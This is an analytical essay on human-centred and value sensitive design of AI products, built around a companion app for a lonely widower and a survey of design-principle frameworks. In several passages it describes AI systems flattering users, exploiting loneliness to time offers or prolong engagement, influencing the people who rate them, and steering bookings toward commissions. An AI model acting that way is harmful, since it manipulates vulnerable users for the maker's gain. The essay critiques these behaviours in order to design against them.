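4. **Evaluate the designs against the requirements.** Customers try the versions while the designers watch and ask questions. If something goes wrong, the designers return to an earlier activity.

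Interviews and observation can reveal things that philosophical argument and benchmarks would miss. Thinking about autonomy in general would not have revealed that a user's tablet was shared, so that a greeting about the user's loneliness the night before might appear in front of a nine-year-old.

The predecessor standard, ISO 13407 (ISO, 1999), set out the same four activities and also called for an appropriate division of functions between users and technology. Designers of AI systems make this division whenever they decide which part of a task the person should keep.

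### Human-centred AI and value sensitive design

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who helped extend human-centred design to AI, argues that AI should amplify people's abilities instead of replacing them, and should be reliable, safe and trustworthy. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, a 2025 framework by Wei Xu, adds that AI systems increasingly take the initiative and sense users' emotions and intentions. Shneiderman has warned that treating AI as a teammate could take control away from people. Xu accepts collaboration with AI, provided that humans lead and make the final decisions.

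Final authority is a good safeguard when the main danger is that a machine will act against someone's wishes, as a self-driving car might. It protects the widower much less, because the app may influence whether he wants to close it, even though he can do so whenever he likes.

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing at the University of Washington in the late 1980s, starts from moral values as well as users' needs. Van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and requirements belongs to the same family of methods. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and revise each in the light of the others. For the companion app, they might look like this:

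- **Conceptual:** who does the decision affect, and which values conflict? Remembering the remark may comfort the widower but reduce his privacy.
- **Empirical:** what do these people value, and how do they behave? Researchers interview the widower and also his daughter, who phones on Sundays and has noticed that he keeps the calls short.
- **Technical:** how does the system support or undermine those values? Engineers check whether a stored remark can reach the software that sends notifications and offers.

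The daughter is an indirect stakeholder, someone the product affects even though she doesn't use it. A team can follow the four activities above without speaking to her, but value sensitive design requires the team to look for indirect stakeholders.

It has been hard to specify which values count under this method. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that defining values as whatever people consider important in life risks confusing their preferences with moral values. Friedman and David Hendry's 2019 book commits the method to at least human well-being, justice and dignity. That helps, but designers still have to decide what dignity requires of a specific feature, such as a greeting.

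### Three ways to fit the principles in

Some would say that human-centred design, done properly, already contains the three principles. BSI's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), the British edition of the standard, lists improving well-being and counteracting harm to health and safety among the benefits of human-centred design. If greeting the widower by mentioning his loneliness made him more isolated, the designers would have failed by the method's own standards.

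This works for harm that designers can measure. But a draft of a related ISO standard describes the approach as focusing "specifically on making systems usable", and a greeting can be easy to use and still keep him at home. Exploitation can also occur without damaging anyone's health. If the company used his remark to time a subscription offer, it would take unfair advantage of him even if he ended up no worse off. According to ISO (2019), companies can use a checklist in the standard to support a claim that they followed it, but following the procedure does not guarantee that they wrote the right requirements.

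A different view treats the principles as side-constraints, limits that users' approval cannot override. The designers could offer any version that customers like, as long as the app never used the remark to delay a goodbye or sell something. Value sensitive design includes a similar technique called "value dams", in which designers discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. But the technique depends on somebody objecting, and people can't object to influence they haven't noticed. Constraints also don't ensure that a product is useful, since an app could respect them all and leave the widower as lonely as before.

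On the most ambitious view, the principles replace the method's aim, so the app would try to strengthen the widower's agency instead of satisfying him. It would remember that he is lonely so that it could suggest phoning someone, and a week without the app would count as a success. That aim suits a language tutor, whose pupil wants to need fewer lessons, but it is presumptuous here because the widower may simply want company in the evening, and the developer should not decide for him that he ought to be making friends.

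Treating the principles as side-constraints handles this decision best, provided the company also tests whether the app relieves loneliness. The app would ask once, in neutral words, whether to remember the remark, then wait for him to raise the subject. If he said he wanted to see more people, it could remind him of that goal.

Testers can script a Monday conversation in which a user mentions that he is lonely, then write 200 versions of Tuesday's conversation. In half of them, he talks about football, looks at a paid feature or says goodnight, and the app fails if it mentions his loneliness. In the other half, he asks for help with his evenings, and the app fails if it doesn't take Monday's remark into account. The ban on mentioning his loneliness should not apply when he seems to be in danger.

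### When the product has shaped the person rating it

Several versions could pass those tests, and designers would normally choose among them by asking customers. But after a month of conversations, the companion may have changed what the widower enjoys and expects. Designers who repeatedly keep the version with the best ratings and build variations on it select for whatever raises ratings, including influence over the people who give them, and preference-based training automates this process.

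Interviews about needs also have this problem once a product is in use. If someone asks the widower what he wants from a companion, he may describe the one he already has.

People prefer flattery and give high ratings to potentially disempowering chats, which suggests that user ratings can mislead designers. Ratings can also mislead when no flattery is involved. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, review a study by McKee and colleagues in which warmth made AI agents more desirable as teammates, although competence better predicted how well they did the task. In another study they review, Cai and colleagues found that an agent's proactive guidance could make people more self-aware while they listened to music, but also made the agent seem less useful. A designer who relied on perceived usefulness might have removed the guidance. *Overreliance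 in Writing Tasks* cites research in which people preferred automated help because it was easier, though their preference did not match the cognitive benefit.

### What workers notice about their own thinking

Surveys can still reveal things that product ratings do not. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and asked them for real examples of that use. Respondents reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59 per cent. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do the task alone, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate its output.

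Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If a worker who rated the AI at 3 had an even chance of reporting critical thinking, the statistical model would predict about a one in five chance at 5, other things being equal. The odds were about 30 per cent higher for each additional point of confidence in oneself, and about 36 per cent higher for each additional point of confidence in evaluating the output. General trust in AI made no significant difference. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, infer that the effect of confidence depends on what people are confident about. A designer who asks only "Do you trust AI?" will therefore miss the difference between confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself.

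The survey does not prove that confidence in AI makes people think less. Workers may be confident because a task is easy and needs little checking. Lee and colleagues also found that respondents sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking. In 55 per cent of the examples where evaluation was relevant, respondents said it took less effort with AI, but this could mean either that the AI supported their judgement or that they exercised less of it. Even someone who uses a draft unchanged may have considered it carefully. The sample was also young, with 72 per cent under 35.

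The reasons people gave are more useful to a designer. Eighty-three respondents described trusting or relying on the AI, and 72 had trouble improving a poor answer. Another 44 lacked time. One of them, a sales representative who had a daily quota and risked losing the job, didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". A compulsory question before each answer would only slow this person down. The employer would have to fix the time pressure, which no test of the AI's output would have revealed.

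Lee and colleagues suggest presenting critical thinking as a way to develop professionally. Their results offer limited support, since only 13 respondents said they thought critically to improve their skills, while 116 wanted to avoid a bad outcome. One of the 116 was a pharmacist who feared suspension if a document was wrong. Showing people what could go wrong with a particular answer seems more promising.

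### What people say they want from AI

Public surveys are harder to turn into a design. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) summarises Pew Research surveys in which Americans, including frequent users, saw AI development as more harmful than beneficial. Respondents also recognised that relying too much on chatbots can erode creativity and problem-solving. Many people evidently use products that worry them, so designers cannot fully infer what people want from either their use or their worries.

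Users reveal more when asked about a particular kind of product. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Danielsson and colleagues on AI companions for managing stress. Participants valued emotional connection but independently feared becoming too reliant and withdrawing from people. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues cite work by De Freitas and colleagues in which people benefited from feeling that a companion was attending to them, whether or not it was human. A companion that remembers what the widower said may give him that feeling. Designers need to keep this benefit without causing the withdrawal that people fear.

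Users' reports are good evidence of what an experience was like, what they were trying to do and what got in the way, but poor evidence of lost skills, influence they didn't notice, or how they would have fared without the product. The white paper by Delft Design for Values describes a workshop on measuring manipulation, led by Michael Klenk. Participants considered regret and the sense of being manipulated as possible indicators. If users report either, a company has good reason to investigate, but if they report neither, that is only weak evidence that they weren't manipulated.

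### Four repairs

Designers can make users' judgements more reliable by changing when they ask, where they ask and whom they ask.

Delayed ratings let people judge advice after seeing how it turned out. A company could ask a random half of users to rate a conversation immediately and the other half a week later, when they know whether the apology or the difficult phone call went well. If one version of the app scores higher only on immediate ratings, it may just leave people feeling good at the time. The company must also contact people who have stopped using the app, or the late ratings will come mostly from satisfied customers. Even then, people may forget details or credit the app for something that would have happened anyway.

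Users should make some choices away from the AI. Delft Design for Values describes an experimental framework that compares people's stated attitudes to privacy with their choices in neutral and manipulative settings. The makers of the companion app could adapt it by asking some customers on a plain settings page whether the app may remember what they tell it, and having the companion ask others in conversation, "May I remember this, so I can be there for you?" If a much larger share agrees in the conversation, the company should use the settings page. The unaided tests proposed earlier similarly assess people's skills away from the AI.

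Non-users can notice changes that users miss. The widower's daughter knows that the Sunday calls have got shorter, and people who tried the app and stopped using it know why they stopped. Designers should consult both groups before and after release. But these people should not decide how the widower lives or read his conversations. The Delft white paper cites Janna van Grunsven and Sabine Roeser's criticism of technology that pushes disabled people to live as much as possible like everyone else. A panel of sociable non-users could make a similar mistake about someone who likes solitude.

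Finally, developers should review products after months of use, because a choice that made sense in the first week can become a habit. The widower, for example, may have agreed to let the app store details of his grief while it was new. After three months, the app could show him what it has stored and ask whether he still wants it kept. The randomised trial described earlier, which compares the app with a version without memory, would also show whether users' goals have shifted.

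### Fourteen principles, five pillars and seven proposals

Several recent lists of design principles are meant to save designers from working all this out anew. Zhu and colleagues drew 14 principles from 106 papers on how people interact with AI agents, software that can act for a user as well as reply. Three evaluators then tried nine products, spending about an hour and a half on each, and rated them on the principles from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). The principle of preventing unhealthy dependency had the lowest average score, −1.22. ChatGPT had the highest overall score, +1.14, and Character.ai had the lowest, −0.36.

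In ninety minutes, an evaluator can spot a clingy message but can't observe someone becoming dependent, so these scores measure risky features, not their effects. Many of the 106 papers also studied older, scripted agents. Zhu and colleagues reply that the principles concern the relationship between people and agents, which changes less than the technology. That is plausible for a principle such as setting accurate expectations, but less convincing for dependency, because few scripted agents could keep someone talking every night for a year.

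Some of the principles are also in tension. One is to use social cues such as warmth to make people more willing to interact, while guarding against too much trust. Another is to track behaviour instead of relying on the preferences users state at the start, because these often differ from what they go on to do. A third is to store users' goals and values. If Nadia says she wants to learn Spanish but keeps clicking "write it for me", the list doesn't settle which should count. Zhu and colleagues do call the principles on dependency, visible intentions and accurate expectations "non-negotiable", which in effect makes them side-constraints.

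In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) deal more carefully with change over time. Their five pillars are specification (agreeing on what the user wants), process (when the agent should act, ask or wait), evaluation (how people judge success), adaptation (what the agent carries forward) and recalibration (how people adjust to the agent). In one example, a traveller tells a booking agent that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves 100 dollars. The agent saves this as a preference, and the traveller keeps accepting it even after a short journey to the airport matters more. Long and Chilton would have the agent ask whether to keep the rule. They also argue that adapting to a system does not necessarily make people better aligned with it, since a traveller who stops checking itineraries may just have become careless.

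The Delft white paper distinguishes three senses of autonomy: agency, freedom from interference, and responsibility for one's reasons. In one chapter, Alfrink (2025, *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*) proposes seven preliminary principles. Three concern the design process: reflecting on how AI changes people's idea of autonomy, examining its actual effects, and letting those affected negotiate what they expect. The other four call for human override, clear information, non-manipulative interfaces, and support for collective autonomy. Alfrink's attention to groups is valuable because institutions and social norms also affect how far people can govern their own lives. But "non-manipulative" is not yet defined precisely enough for two testers to apply it in the same way.

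| Principle | Zhu and colleagues | Long and Chilton | Alfrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect cognitive agency | Share control; prevent unhealthy dependency | Help people match their reliance to what the agent can do | Human override; clear information |
| Do not exploit | Remove features that foster dependency | No direct rule | Interfaces that don't manipulate |
| Align with the user's values | Store goals and values as well as past actions | Clarify intentions; keep saved preferences open to change | Negotiate expectations with those affected |

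None of the lists has a rule against unfair gain. Suppose the booking agent clarifies what the traveller wants, asks before paying, reports the price and lets her edit her preferences, but always proposes whichever suitable flight earns the agent's maker the highest commission. The agent could still do well on all five of Long and Chilton's pillars. The companion app could also score better on Zhu and colleagues' criteria and still charge the widower more because he is bereaved.

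The lists have this gap because they mainly describe the relationship between a user and an agent, but the party that gains is a company. Zhu and colleagues dropped a candidate principle because it concerned the design process rather than the agent's behaviour. The Delft white paper discusses exploitation directly only in a chapter on work, where Víctor Muñoz Sanz describes automated greenhouses that use performance rankings to encourage workers to compete. He also recalls the sociologist Michael Burawoy's argument that managers win consent by giving workers an "illusion of choice". A streak in a companion app can work similarly. Teams that use any of these lists should add the earlier requirements on engagement figures, prices, commissions and leaving.

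### Whether to build a chatbot at all

Most of this advice assumes a conversational system. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue that the chatbot form is itself part of the problem. A search engine shows several sources for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer and hides what it left out. It may offer follow-up questions, but it rarely prompts the user to dispute the answer. Its conversational manner also encourages users to trust it and confide in it, so someone who came for homework help can drift into talking about their mental health.

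They would prefer tools that do a defined job and leave the surrounding judgement to the user. Sliders or simulations, for example, let people see how a result changes when they alter an assumption. Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads and cites them in its answers, is a partial example. For the person with the job problem, a table comparing income, hours and risk under each option might make the trade-offs clearer than a conversation.

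Other proposals keep the conversation but change its form. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes replacing the chatbot's single voice with several personas or a structured deliberation. It also observes that researchers have mostly evaluated such pluralistic systems with automated measures or expert judgements, and seldom with users. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that people chat with language models in the same kind of interface they use to text friends. It suggests interfaces that emphasise how models differ from people, and accepts that these interfaces may be harder to use.

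The experimental evidence for abandoning chat is narrow. In *Mind the Style* (2026), participants did better on a navigation task without a chatbot. The map already showed the information they needed, and the researchers had told participants to keep their exchanges short, so the result applies to structured tasks of that kind. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that conversation can help language learners and people with certain disabilities, and Bye and Kuhlmann make a similar case for neurodivergent users.

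Removing the chat would not remove exploitation either, since social media feeds hold people's attention without talking to them. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues themselves warn that specialised tools will cause many of the same harms if the same few companies control the computing power, data and labour behind them.

Their argument is still a useful check on the first steps of human-centred design. The requirement that the widower shouldn't have to explain his bereavement every evening assumes that he will be talking to software. If the designers had begun with his loneliness, they might have built a diary that shows which evenings are hardest and offers to ring a friend. It would keep a record of his loneliness without claiming to have missed him. Nobody knows whether a diary would help him more than a companion, but the company could add it as a third option in the six-month trial of its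 app. If the diary relieved loneliness just as well, some customers might still prefer talking to a companion, but the company could no longer defend features that deepen attachment as a remedy for loneliness.
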